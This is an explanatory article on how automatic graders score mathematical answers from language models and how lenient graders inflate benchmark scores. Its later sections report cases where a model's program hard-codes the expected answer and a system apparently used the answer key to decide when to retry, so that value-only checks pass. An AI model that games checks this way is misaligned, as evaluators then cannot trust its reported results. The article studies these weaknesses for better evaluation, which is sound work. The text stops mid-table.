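# Automatic grading of mathematical answers from AI models, and how lenient graders inflate scores

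## How automatic grading works and what leniency means

A mathematical benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers give to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to measure how well it does mathematics. The result is usually the percentage of problems the model got right. One evaluation can produce thousands of responses, far more than anyone wants to read, so researchers use an automatic grader to label each one correct or incorrect. The grader, which many papers call a verifier, may be a computer program, a second language model or a proof checker. Graders make mistakes in both directions. A grader is lenient if it tends to accept responses it should reject, which can make a model look better at mathematics than it is.

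Benchmarks differ in what a response has to contain. Every answer on the AIME, an American high-school contest that AI researchers often use, is a whole number from 0 to 999. Other benchmarks allow any mathematical expression. The answers in MATH, a large collection of competition problems, include fractions, roots, intervals and polynomials. Proof benchmarks require a complete written argument. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), human experts gave between 0 and 7 points to each solution on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

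### From response to score

A very easy benchmark problem might be to write 16/64 in lowest terms. The reference answer, or key, stored in the benchmark is 1/4. The prompt includes an instruction to box the final answer using a command from LaTeX, the typesetting language used for mathematics. The model writes a few lines of working and ends with a boxed 1/4.

A rule-based grader first extracts the answer by copying the contents of the last box in the response, and ignores the working. It then normalises the answer by stripping units, currency signs and stray formatting, and by rewriting different notations for the same fraction as one string. Next, it compares the result with the key. If the strings differ, it can check whether the two are numerically equal, or use a computer algebra system to subtract one from the other and see whether the difference simplifies to zero. A match at any stage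 counts as correct. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), a paper on model training, uses a grader that follows this order, accepts numbers that agree to within a millionth, and stops any symbolic check after five seconds.

The benchmark score is the share of responses the grader marks correct. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform, averages a model's repeated attempts at each problem first and then averages across problems.

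Some responses are never compared with the answer key. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), an evaluation of small models running on local hardware, separates wrong answers from extraction failures, where the model wrote something but the program found no usable answer in it, and from hard failures such as crashes and timeouts. Both kinds of failure count as incorrect in its scores. The *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) benchmark likewise treats a parsing error or a timeout as a mismatch. This is a sensible default, but it lowers scores for reasons that may have nothing to do with mathematics, so it helps to know the grader's coverage, meaning the share of responses on which it returns a verdict. A program that takes the last number in the text when it finds no boxed answer can give credit to wrong answers. *Entropy Regularization* avoids this method because a number in the working may happen to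 match the key.

Many pipelines now use a judge model, a language model that acts as grader, for part or all of the comparison. MathArena relied on a rule-based parser for its research questions until August 2026, when Dekoninck and colleagues replaced it with a judge because harder problems had made the parser brittle. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) combines rules with a judge, and sends a mathematical response to the judge only if the rules failed to confirm it. The judge can then accept a correct answer that the rules missed because of unusual notation, but wrong answers accepted by the rules still count as correct, and any that the judge accepts raise the score further.

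### Four standards of correctness

The grader accepted the boxed 1/4. Now suppose the working above the box reads: cancel the 6 on the top with the 6 on the bottom, leaving 1/4. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give this trick as an example of numerical coincidence, one of six ways in which they saw models reach right answers through unsound work. Whether the grader made a mistake depends on which standard it was meant to enforce. There are four to choose from, each stricter than the one before:

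1. The right value. The final answer equals the key, in whatever notation. Both 1/4 and 0.25 qualify.
2. A complete answer in the requested form. A decimal no longer qualifies if the problem specifies a fraction in lowest terms, nor does the maximum of a function alone if the problem also calls for the point where it occurs.
3. Valid reasoning. The steps on the page lead to the answer, without errors or lucky jumps.
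4. A full proof. The argument establishes the result completely, covering every case and justifying every claim that needs it.

Cancelling the sixes gives the right value in the requested form, so accepting the response is a true positive under either of those standards, but a false positive under a standard that requires valid reasoning.

Models can also reach the right answer to hard problems through invalid reasoning. Mang and colleagues reproduce a model's attempt at an olympiad question that asks for every pair of functions f and g on the positive integers satisfying a certain equation. After two failed guesses, the model tries f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 without deriving them, and checks the pair only at n = 1. Its argument that no other pair exists wrongly computes f(f(n)) as n² instead of n. The last line of the response matches the answer key exactly, so a grader designed to read only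 that line would mark it correct, but an olympiad examiner would give the solution very little credit.

The difference between valid reasoning and a full proof is subtler, and proof graders have to decide how much to forgive. On the simplified scale of Luong and colleagues, a fully correct, rigorous and complete solution gets 7 points and one with minor errors gets 6. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, scores each proof from 0 to 1 and passes those at 0.9 or above, which allows small gaps in exposition.

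*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, treats the intended standard as the designer's choice. The case for checking only the final answer is mostly practical. A program can do it easily at any scale, and a blind guess on the AIME succeeds only once in a thousand tries. But few guesses are blind, and Luong and colleagues point out that guessing a short answer is often much easier than deriving it. The choice of standard may also favor some models over others. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) rates models on the quality of their written solutions and normally admits only fully correct ones. When it admitted every solution with a correct final answer, the ratings changed, and one model, Gemini 3 Flash, got its best ratings from solutions that reached the answer without justifying it. A grader's published error rate is therefore hard to interpret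 without knowing which standard the auditors applied.

### Counting a grader's errors

Once the standard is fixed, each verdict falls into one of four cells when compared with an independent label. The counts below come from Luong and colleagues, who checked a judge model against human grades on short-answer olympiad problems, using a correct final answer as the standard.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
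|---|---|---|---|
| Correct according to humans | 517 | 8 | 525 |
| Incorrect according to humans | 1 | 274 | 275 |
| Total | 518 | 282 | 800 |

A false positive is a response that the grader accepts although it does not meet the standard; there is one. A false negative is a response that the grader rejects although it does meet the standard; there are eight. The other measures are ratios of these cells:

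- The false-positive rate is the share of incorrect responses that the grader accepts: 1 in 275, or 0.4%.
- Recall is the share of correct responses that the grader accepts: 517 in 525, or 98.5%.
- Precision is the share of accepted responses that are in fact correct: 517 in 518, or 99.8%.
- The accepted-error share is one minus precision, the share of accepted responses that are in fact incorrect: 1 in 518, or 0.2%.

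This grader is very good and, if anything, slightly strict. It gives a score of 64.8% where the humans give 65.6%.

The false-positive rate and the accepted-error share are easy to confuse because both have the number of false positives as their numerator, but they can differ widely. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found precision above 99% for three widely used rule-based graders, meaning that less than 1% of the answers they accepted were wrong. High precision alone does not guarantee that a grader rejects almost all wrong answers. Suppose a grader receives 1,000 responses, 900 of them correct, and accepts 810 of the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Its precision is 99%, but it has accepted 8% of the wrong answers. Its precision is high partly because only 100 of the responses were wrong.

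### Leniency and random error

Gupta and Joshi call a grader's error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is right. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a particular word. Leniency is a systematic bias towards accepting responses, and an overall accuracy figure can hide it completely.

The clearest example comes from outside mathematics. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models judged feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The judges typically recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, this leniency had little effect on overall accuracy. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and 75% of the invalid feedback would still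 get about 91% of its verdicts right.

Other judges also err toward leniency. In *OSReward* (2026), where judges decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer, wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections three to one, and about two to one for the strongest judges. Such ratios depend on how many failures the test set contains, so error rates are safer to compare. On university proofs, Gonzalez and colleagues found that one judge, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 90.2% where human experts passed 67.7%. Some of that gap would have cancelled out if the judge's mistakes had been split evenly between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

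### How grader errors change the score

The effect on a benchmark score follows from simple bookkeeping. Accepted responses come from two places. Correct responses make up a share of the total equal to the model's true accuracy, and the grader accepts a fraction of them equal to its recall. Incorrect responses make up the rest, and the grader accepts a fraction of those equal to its false-positive rate. Adding the two gives:

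observed score = (true accuracy × recall) + ((1 − true accuracy) × false-positive rate)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same identity from the law of total probability. Anyone who knows both error rates can estimate the true accuracy by solving the identity for it. In a finite sample, the observed score will vary a little around the expected score that the identity gives.

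Take a grader with a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and give it 1,000 responses from each of three models.

| True accuracy | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | Observed score | Accepted-error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 90 | 18.8% | 47.9% |
| 40% | 392 | 60 | 45.2% | 13.3% |
| 90% | 882 | 10 | 89.2% | 1.1% |

The same grader, used in all three rows, adds 8.8 points to the weakest model's score and 5.2 to the middle one's, but takes 0.8 off the strongest model's. False positives can only occur on wrong answers, and there are 900 of those in the top row but only 100 in the bottom one. A strong model also gives more correct answers, so the grader has more chances to reject one unfairly.

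The two effects cancel when a model's true accuracy equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the share of correct answers that the grader rejects. Here that is 10 / (10 + 2), or about 83%. The grader overstates the accuracy of models below that level and understates the accuracy of models above it. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a much worse judge accepts 30% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of right ones, so the effects cancel at 75%.

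Random grading errors also inflate low scores. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, a model with a true accuracy of 10% scores 14%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% scores 86%. These errors raise the scores of models with a true accuracy below 50% and lower the scores of those above it. If the grader accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than it rejects correct ones, that threshold rises above 50%, and the grader inflates the scores of a wider range of models.

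Leniency inflates the lowest scores the most in relative terms. With the grader in the table, a model that truly solves 1% of a benchmark would score 10.9%, and a model that solves nothing would score 10%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same effect in content moderation, where the relative error from false positives grows as the false-positive rate divided by the true rate. Leniency therefore probably matters most on new and difficult benchmarks, where scores are usually low and a few points can look like a breakthrough.

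Leniency also narrows the gaps between models' scores. The true gap between the 40% model and the 90% model is 50 points, but the observed gap is 44, because the identity multiplies every difference by recall minus the false-positive rate, here 0.88. The ranking stays the same as long as the grader's error rates are the same for both models.

Much depends on that proviso, which Jain and colleagues rely on but call a strong assumption. Huang and colleagues found that the recall of rule-based graders falls as models get stronger, which would lower the best models' scores further. False-positive rates can also change with model strength. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader working without an answer key that caught 68% of wrong responses from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. With those figures in the identity and recall kept at 98%, a model with a true accuracy of 40% scores 58.4%, while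 one with 90% scores 96.5%. The weaker model still gains more, but the stronger one no longer scores below its true accuracy.

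## Comparing final answers by rule

Two answers are textually identical if they consist of the same characters, and mathematically equivalent if they denote the same object, such as a number, a set or a function. For example, 1/2 and 0.5 are different strings that denote the same number, and (x − 1)² and x² − 2x + 1 are different expressions that have the same value for every x. A rule-based grader should accept any answer equivalent to the key, but its input is text, and most of its errors occur when it interprets that text as mathematics.

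Equivalence can also depend on the problem. Huang and colleagues describe a problem that asked for an angle, where the key was π/4 and a rule-based grader rejected the model's answer of 45°. In another of their examples, the key was the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, and the grader rejected the model's written-out formula, n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24.

### Finding the answer

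Graders usually look for a boxed answer first. A boxed fraction contains its own braces, so a program that stopped at the first closing brace would cut `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` off after the 1. The function on NVIDIA's *equivalence match* documentation page instead starts at the last box in the response and counts opening and closing braces until they balance.

Many graders fall back on looser rules when a response has no boxed answer. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils* contains a grader adapted from the one Alibaba's Qwen team wrote for its Qwen2.5-Math models. Without a box, it looks for a phrase such as "the answer is". If it finds none, it takes the last number in the response.

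The extraction rule alone can change a score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three rules to the same responses. A strict rule, which required four hash signs before the answer, gave 1,159 correct answers. Taking the last number raised the count to 1,192, because some responses continued after the marker or gave their final value later. A looser set of patterns gave only 720, because some of the patterns matched intermediate arithmetic.

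The differences are much larger when a model doesn't follow the requested format. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) graded 4,000 responses by Qwen3-8B to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The prompt specified a last line beginning with "Answer:", but Qwen3-8B had learned in training to box its answers. A grader that searched only the last 300 characters for an "Answer:" line gave the model 18.55%. The same responses scored 78.15% once the grader also looked for boxes. The 300-character limit is there to save time. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* has the same limit, with a comment that the longest answer in MATH-500 has 159 characters.

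### Cleaning the text

In LaTeX, `\frac`, `\dfrac` and `\tfrac` all produce a fraction and differ only in its size on the page. The grading script that came with MATH in 2021 handled such variations with a list of string rules. It rewrote all three commands as `\frac`, supplied missing braces, and turned a plain 1/2 into a LaTeX fraction. It also deleted spaces, dollar signs, degree signs and the commands that stretch brackets. Then it checked whether the model's answer and the reference answer were the same string, without doing any algebra.

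Many later graders kept these rules and added to them. The grader in AReaL, training software from inclusionAI, takes much of its logic from the MATH release, and the ModelScope grader makes the same repairs to fractions and roots.

However, string rules cannot cover every way of writing an answer. They leave √8 and 2√2 as different strings, and likewise (p − q)/2 and ½(p − q). They also delete some text, which is harmless for a dollar sign that only marks the start of a formula but can remove meaning when the text is a unit.

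### Numbers within a tolerance

If both answers are numbers, the grader can compare their values. It needs some tolerance, because a model may write 0.333333 where the key has 1/3. An absolute tolerance is a fixed limit on the difference, while a relative tolerance is a fraction of the answer and so permits larger errors in larger numbers.

There is no standard setting for how closely numerical answers must match. The ModelScope grader uses a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand. The default in HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution* is one part in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. The default rounding setting in CAMEL-AI's *camel.verifiers.math verifier* is six decimal places.

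Even the loosest of these settings can be too strict for rounded answers. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a chemistry problem whose answer key lists a pressure of 26.3 torr. The model calculated 26.32, which rounds to 26.3. The two values differ by about 0.08%, more than seven times what the ModelScope setting permits.

### Symbolic comparison and its limits

To compare answers that contain variables, most graders use SymPy, a free algebra library for Python. They convert each answer from LaTeX into a SymPy expression, subtract one from the other, and simplify the result. In the example from SymPy's tutorial, (x + 1)² − (x² + 2x + 1) simplifies to 0, so the two expressions are equivalent, while (x + 1)² − (x² − 2x + 1) simplifies to 4x, so those two are not. Graders subtract because SymPy's ordinary equality test checks only whether two expressions have identical form,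 according to SymPy's *Development Tips*.

No program can decide for every pair of expressions whether they are equal. In 1968, the mathematician Daniel Richardson studied expressions built from a variable, the rational numbers and a few constants such as π, using arithmetic, sines, exponentials and absolute values. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such expression, whether it equals zero everywhere. The proof uses the fact that sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. This lets an expression encode whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no algorithm can decide for all polynomial equations.

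Most benchmark answers are far simpler. For polynomials with rational coefficients, a program can always expand both answers and compare the coefficients. In practice, symbolic graders fail for more ordinary reasons. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) notes that simplification is not exhaustive and may reject equivalent expressions, so it sends every symbolic rejection to a vote of three judge models. Often the program misreads the LaTeX before it does any algebra. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a SymPy-based comparison failed to match −4ni with −4in, where the key had the imaginary unit i in upright type and the model did not.

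A quicker test is to substitute numbers for the variables and compare the results. If the two results differ at any point by more than rounding error, the expressions are not equivalent. Agreement is weaker evidence. For example, x and √(x²) are equal at every positive number but not at negative ones, so a program that samples only positive values will miss the difference. For polynomials, agreement at enough points can be conclusive. If two polynomials of degree five or less agree exactly at six different points, they are the same, because their difference could have at most five roots if it were nonzero.

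*Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) uses this kind of sampling to check formulas while a model is still writing its solution. Its checker returns one of four outcomes: "holds", which means only that the numbers agreed, "fails", "not evaluable" or "timeout".

General algebra software can also leave a comparison undecided. SymPy's `equals` method, which tests random points, returns "None" when it cannot decide, and the equality test in the Wolfram Language stays unevaluated. A benchmark grader has to give a mark even then. The ModelScope grader counts an answer as incorrect unless one of its tests confirms a match, and this default is one reason rule-based graders reject so many correct answers.

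### Math-Verify

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, makes a widely used open-source grader called *Math-Verify* that combines all these steps. To find the answer, the program tries patterns from the most specific to the most general. For each pattern, it works backwards from the last match in the text until it finds one it can convert into a SymPy expression. It then compares the answers as strings, by structure and by numerical value, and checks whether their difference simplifies to zero. It also compares finite sets element by element and matrices entry by entry, and recognises that a < 2 and 2 > a are the same condition.

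The program treats the key and the response differently. If the key is the inequality 1 < x < 2, the program accepts the interval (1, 2). If the key is the interval, the program rejects the inequality by default, because a model asked to solve an inequality might otherwise get credit for copying the inequality from the question.

In February 2025 Hugging Face used Math-Verify to regrade all 3,751 models on its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that included 1,324 hard MATH problems. The previous grader required every response to end with a fixed sentence, and it failed to parse many intervals and matrices. According to *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the average model gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 points. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled because the old grader could not extract the boxed answers they usually gave.

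*Scorer Choice* found a similar jump on the Qwen3-8B responses. Switching from string comparison to Math-Verify raised the MATH-500 score from 78.15% to 96.35%. On the 2024 AIME, where every answer is a whole number, the switch added only 2.5 points. Neither paper's comparison used independent labels, so part of the gains could come from wrong answers that Math-Verify accepts. But the published examples of answers that only Math-Verify accepted, such as 2√2 for √8, are plainly correct in both papers.

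### How often rules reject correct answers

Huang and colleagues measured this directly on a fixed collection of responses, separately from their training experiments. They drew problems from four mathematical datasets and had GPT-4o label each response against the answer key. Two human annotators agreed closely with those labels on a sample of 1,000 responses. The researchers then ran three rule-based graders on responses from one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

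Precision fell below 99% only once, to 98.8% for Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1, the hardest dataset. Recall, the share of correct answers that a grader accepts, was lower. The grader from the Verl training library, which relies mainly on string matching, averaged about 86%. Huang and colleagues give this as their headline figure, but Qwen's grader and Math-Verify, which can interpret LaTeX, averaged 92% and 93%. On Skywork-OR1, recall was only 78% for Verl's grader, 86% for Qwen's and 88% for Math-Verify. On a general-science dataset, where answers take many more forms, it fell to between 35% and 58%.

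Math-Verify's recall averaged 92% on responses from the two strongest models tested, lower than on responses from the weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this drop to hard problems that only strong models solve, because the answers to those problems are more complicated to compare.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of these failures. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning and checked whether four graders still accepted them. The test also included some deliberately wrong answers and produced 307,420 verdicts in total. Two graders were configurations of Math-Verify, one reading LaTeX and the other only plain expressions. The third was a string normaliser of the kind used for the DeepSeek-Math model. The fourth was a cascade that tried exact string matching, then numerical comparison, then SymPy.

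| Grader | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Coverage | Accepted where it returned a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

Whitespace and punctuation, rather than difficult mathematics, accounted for 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures. That configuration accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop or a line break. The two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a paper that names Math-Verify but not the configuration omits important information.

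The cascade's row is unusual because its coverage is incomplete. The cascade rejected no equivalent rewrites, but it crashed or returned no verdict on 12.7% of them, including every set and every unreduced fraction. If a benchmark counts a crash as incorrect, as many do, the model loses the mark just as it would from a wrong rejection. Fixing crashes requires a better parser, though, while fixing wrong rejections requires a better comparison. The distinction also matters when testing for leniency, because a grader that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have a false-positive rate of zero without having judged any of them.

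Xin scored each grader only on the kinds of answer it claims to handle, so the four percentages do not cover exactly the same rewrites. About 40% of the reference answers were synthetic. Without them, the string normaliser drops to 87.8%, slightly below the cascade at 88.3%, although Xin describes the order as unchanged. Models also produce some rewrites more often than others, which may be why Math-Verify recognised around 93% of correct answers in the tests by Huang and colleagues but far fewer of Xin's rewrites. Xin does not estimate the effect on any model's benchmark score.

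### How rules accept wrong answers

Xin also tested wrong answers that differed from the key by one. Three of the graders rejected all of them. Of the answers it judged, the cascade rejected all 1,081 with a key below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with a key of 10,000 or more.

The cause is its relative tolerance of 0.0001. Suppose the key is a positive number N and the response is off by d. A grader with relative tolerance t accepts the response if

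d / N ≤ t, which is the same as N ≥ d / t.

With a relative tolerance of 0.0001, an answer that is off by 1 passes once the key reaches 1 / 0.0001, or 10,000. An answer of 9,001 fails when the key is 9,000 because it is off by about 0.011%, but 10,001 passes when the key is 10,000 because it is off by exactly 0.01%. An answer that is off by 7 passes once the key reaches 70,000. A stricter tolerance only raises the threshold. At one part in a billion, off-by-one answers still pass when the key is a billion or more. Comparing whole numbers exactly would remove the problem.

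Over the whole test, the cascade accepted 16.0% of the off-by-one answers, but that figure depends entirely on how many large keys the test contained. The rate would be zero on the AIME, where no answer exceeds 999, and 100% on a benchmark whose answers were all above 10,000. The AReaL code includes a comment that relative tolerance significantly affects GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with very large numbers.

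Graders can also accept wrong answers because of how they extract and clean the text. The ModelScope grader, as written, would accept every wrong answer in this table.

| Key | Wrong answer accepted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | To allow for percentages, it also accepts the key multiplied or divided by 100 |
| 5 km | 5 m | It deletes units |
| 10 percent decrease | 10 percent increase | Its list of units includes "increase" and "decrease" |
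| [0, 1), in a box | [0, 1] | It compares the endpoints of intervals but ignores the type of bracket |
| 12 | "She pays 15, which is 3 more than 12." | With no box to read, it takes the last number |
| 1/2, without a box | 2 | It extracts the key in the same way, and so reads 1/2 as 2 |

The error in the first row could affect even the AIME, where 5 and 500 are both possible answers. The error in the last row is worse than ordinary leniency because the grader would also reject the correct answer.

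Parsing can produce similar errors. The old grader on the Open LLM Leaderboard parsed the equation of a plane, 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, as 0. If it parsed the key the same way, any other plane written with zero on the right, such as x + y + z = 0, would match. In Python, the ^ symbol means exclusive-or, an operation on binary digits, rather than a power. A grader that runs the answer 2^3 as Python code therefore gets 1 instead of 8, and accepts it if the key is 1.

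Many of these rules are meant to keep graders from rejecting correct answers. Ma and colleagues describe a grader that rejected 4.9 N·m when the key was 4.9 J, although a newton-metre of work is a joule. Deleting units would have fixed this, but it would also have let an answer in metres match a key in kilometres. A grader that reads only the last box misses part of an answer split across two. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), a model put the numbers from −2 to 2 in one box and those from 10 to 14 in another. The key listed all ten, and two of the three rule-based graders tested rejected the response. Collecting every box would recover such answers, but it could also include a guess the model had boxed earlier and then abandoned.

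Rule-based graders tend to be strict. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. In a separate audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. A low score from such a grader may therefore reflect formatting as much as mathematical errors.

False positives are rarer, but they are systematic. A grader that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 will do so for every model on every attempt, so running the benchmark again does not average the error away. This inflates the scores of models that make the mistakes the rules fail to catch. A grader with 99% precision on one set of problems may also be less precise on another with larger numbers or more units.

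## Grading answers computed by programs that the model writes

Rule-based graders make many of their mistakes while converting a model's text into mathematics. Some benchmarks avoid that step by having the model write a program, usually in Python. The grader runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a time limit, and compares the value it returns with the reference answer. In the tests for *Formula-One Prompting* (2026), programs had 30 seconds to run, and a decimal answer had to be within a millionth of the reference answer.

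The program also does the arithmetic instead of the language model, which may plan a calculation well but still multiply two large numbers wrongly. However, a program can return the right value by a wrong method, and a grader that compares only values will accept it.

### From Codex to program-aided prompting

*A neural network solves, explains, and generates university math problems* (Drori, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, a system built around Codex, an OpenAI model trained on text and code. Codex turned each problem into a Python program, often little more than a call to SymPy. One problem was to find the size of a bacteria population after an hour, given its growth rate and a starting size of 4,000. The program used SymPy to integrate the rate over the hour, then added 4,000.

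The test set had 265 questions: 25 from each of seven courses at MIT and Columbia, and 15 from each of six topics in MATH. It left out questions that needed a proof or came with an image. Codex solved 71% of the course questions when the prompt added only stock phrases such as "use SymPy". With solved examples of similar questions in the prompt, the figure rose to 81%, the paper's headline result, though its own count of 213 of 265 is closer to 80%. The researchers reworded the remaining questions by hand. GPT-3, which answered in text, solved 18.8% of the course questions without examples. An answer counted as correct if the program printed or returned the right value.

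In *PAL*, published later in 2022, Gao, Madaan and colleagues turned the idea into a general way of prompting called program-aided language models. Their prompts contain a few worked examples in which the steps are lines of code. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so the code sets `tennis_balls = 5` and `bought_balls = 2 * 3`, then adds them. The examples leave out the final number because Python will compute it. Program of Thoughts, also from 2022, is very similar, but according to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), it uses prompts written for each benchmark, while PAL's are generic.

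On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Codex scored 72.0% with PAL and 65.6% when it reasoned in words. Gao and colleagues then made GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. The score fell to 61.2% with PAL and to 23.1% with reasoning in words. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the written reasoning was nearly the same for the small and large numbers, which suggests that most of the loss came from arithmetic.

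### The FrontierMath answer function

FrontierMath is a set of 338 very difficult problems, written and vetted by mathematicians for the research group Epoch AI. The prompt in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which covers the 43 hardest problems, lets the model reason in text and run Python code before it submits the code of a function named `answer`. The function must take no parameters, print nothing and contain no comments. Within 30 seconds, it must return an object of the type named in the prompt, often an integer or a SymPy expression. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none. The other 295 problems use the same format.

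A model can do the calculation over many earlier Python calls, each with its own 30-second limit, and then submit a function that contains only `return 72`. The model is prompted to explain its reasoning before it submits, but the score depends only on the answer.

A stated type makes the comparison easier. Python stores whole numbers exactly, so a grader can check them without any tolerance. One of the public FrontierMath problems, as originally worded, had the answer 281,718,171,540. The cascade in Xin's tests would accept any whole number within about 28 million of that, but an exact comparison accepts only the number itself. If the model's answer is a SymPy expression, the grader can apply the usual symbolic or numerical checks without interpreting any LaTeX in it. The applied-mathematics benchmark *HARDMath2* (2025), for example, evaluates both expressions at random values between one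 and two.

The prompt does not specify how to compare the returned value with the answer key, which matters when a function returns the wrong type. In Python, the number 72 equals 72.0 but not the text "72". The logical value `True` also equals 1, so a function that returned `True` could match a key of 1 unless the grader checked the type first.

A function still running after 30 seconds has returned nothing to compare, so under these rules it should score zero, even if it would have returned the right answer a minute later. The comparison can also stall. SymPy hung on some complex expressions in *HARP* (2024), a benchmark of competition problems, so HARP's grader stops any answer check after 10 seconds.

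Luong and colleagues object that restricting answers to numbers and SymPy objects narrows the range of problems a benchmark can include, and that a model can still lose the mark for small errors of format or syntax. The grader can also be faulty. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a fault from January 2026 in the grading of one problem, separate from the errors in problems that Epoch AI corrected that June. After fixing the fault, Epoch AI regraded the stored answers and credited five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 with solving the problem. Scores at that time came from 48 private problems, so each problem was worth about two percentage points.

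Server errors can also lower a model's score. Epoch AI marked three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 Tier 4 attempts incorrect because the model's servers still returned errors after at least ten retries.

### What a successful run establishes

A successful run shows only that the program returned a particular value in a particular environment, not that the program represents the problem correctly. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter will run a wrong program as written, so mistakes in translating the problem into code go unchecked. If the value matches a correct key, the answer is right, but the program may still contain mistakes that do not change the answer. The run also does not show whether the model derived the value or guessed it, or whether a general claim holds beyond the cases the program tried.

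Even the link between program and value needs a record of the actual output. The supplement to the paper by Drori and colleagues lists each program beside its recorded answer, and in at least two cases the printed program would not produce that answer. One question asks for the ellipse with foci at (−2, 2) and (4, 2) and eccentricity 1/3. The recorded answer is correct:

(x − 1)²/81 + (y − 2)²/72 = 1

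The program, however, centres its ellipse at the origin and would print the expression x²/5 + 9y²/40 − 1.

The other question asks for the centre and radius of the circle x² + 2x + y² = 4. The recorded answer, (−1, 0) and √5, is also correct, but the program would print a "radius" that still contains x and y. The supplement labels both questions as solved automatically. The researchers may have run different versions of the programs, but going by the printed code, both are false positives even under the right-value standard. A grader that ran the code and compared its output with the key would have rejected both.

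### A program that always reports convergence

Davis (2022), in *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems*, found a program in the same paper that gave the right answer without using any of its own calculations. The question was whether this alternating series converges:

1 − 1/4 + 1/9 − 1/16 + …

It does. The terms alternate in sign and shrink steadily towards zero, which is enough to guarantee convergence. The program went about it as follows:

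1. It defined the infinite series as a SymPy object, `s`, without evaluating it.
2. It called `limit(s, n, oo)`, which asks for the limit of `s` as n goes to infinity. But n is only the counter inside the sum, so the sum as a whole does not vary with n. SymPy returned the series unevaluated.
3. It did nothing with that result.
4. It ended with the fixed text "The series converges."

Davis describes the program as printing this text, but the last line is a bare string with no print command. An interactive Python session would display it, but an ordinary script would show nothing. In both cases, Codex had written the answer into the program before Python calculated anything. Davis adds that the solved example in the prompt had the same fault, so Codex may have copied the pattern.

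A grader whose answer key is "converges" would accept this answer, even though it was reached without valid reasoning, like getting 1/4 from 16/64 by cancelling the sixes. Davis also criticised the system for ignoring instructions in some questions and for apparently using the answer key to decide when to try again.

### Altering the problem

Changing the series to one that diverges exposes the fault. Dropping the n² from the denominators leaves 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which diverges because its running total alternates between 1 and 0. With this series in the program, the last line is still "The series converges," because the program's answer does not depend on the series.

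For the original series, the supplement contains a longer program that reports convergence unless SymPy identifies the sum as infinite. This program does test the sum, but the test is wrong because a series can diverge without growing to infinity. The program would also report that 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … converges.

One alteration may not be enough. Another program in the supplement uses the integral test, which compares a series with the area under a matching curve. For the series with terms 1/2ⁿ, it checks whether the area under 1/2ˣ is finite, but it measures from x = 0 when the series starts at n = 1. This doesn't affect the result for 1/2ⁿ. However, the area under 1/x² between 0 and 1 is infinite, so the program would wrongly report that the series with terms 1/n² diverges. The table shows what Davis's example and this program would report.

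| Program | Terms of the series | Program's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
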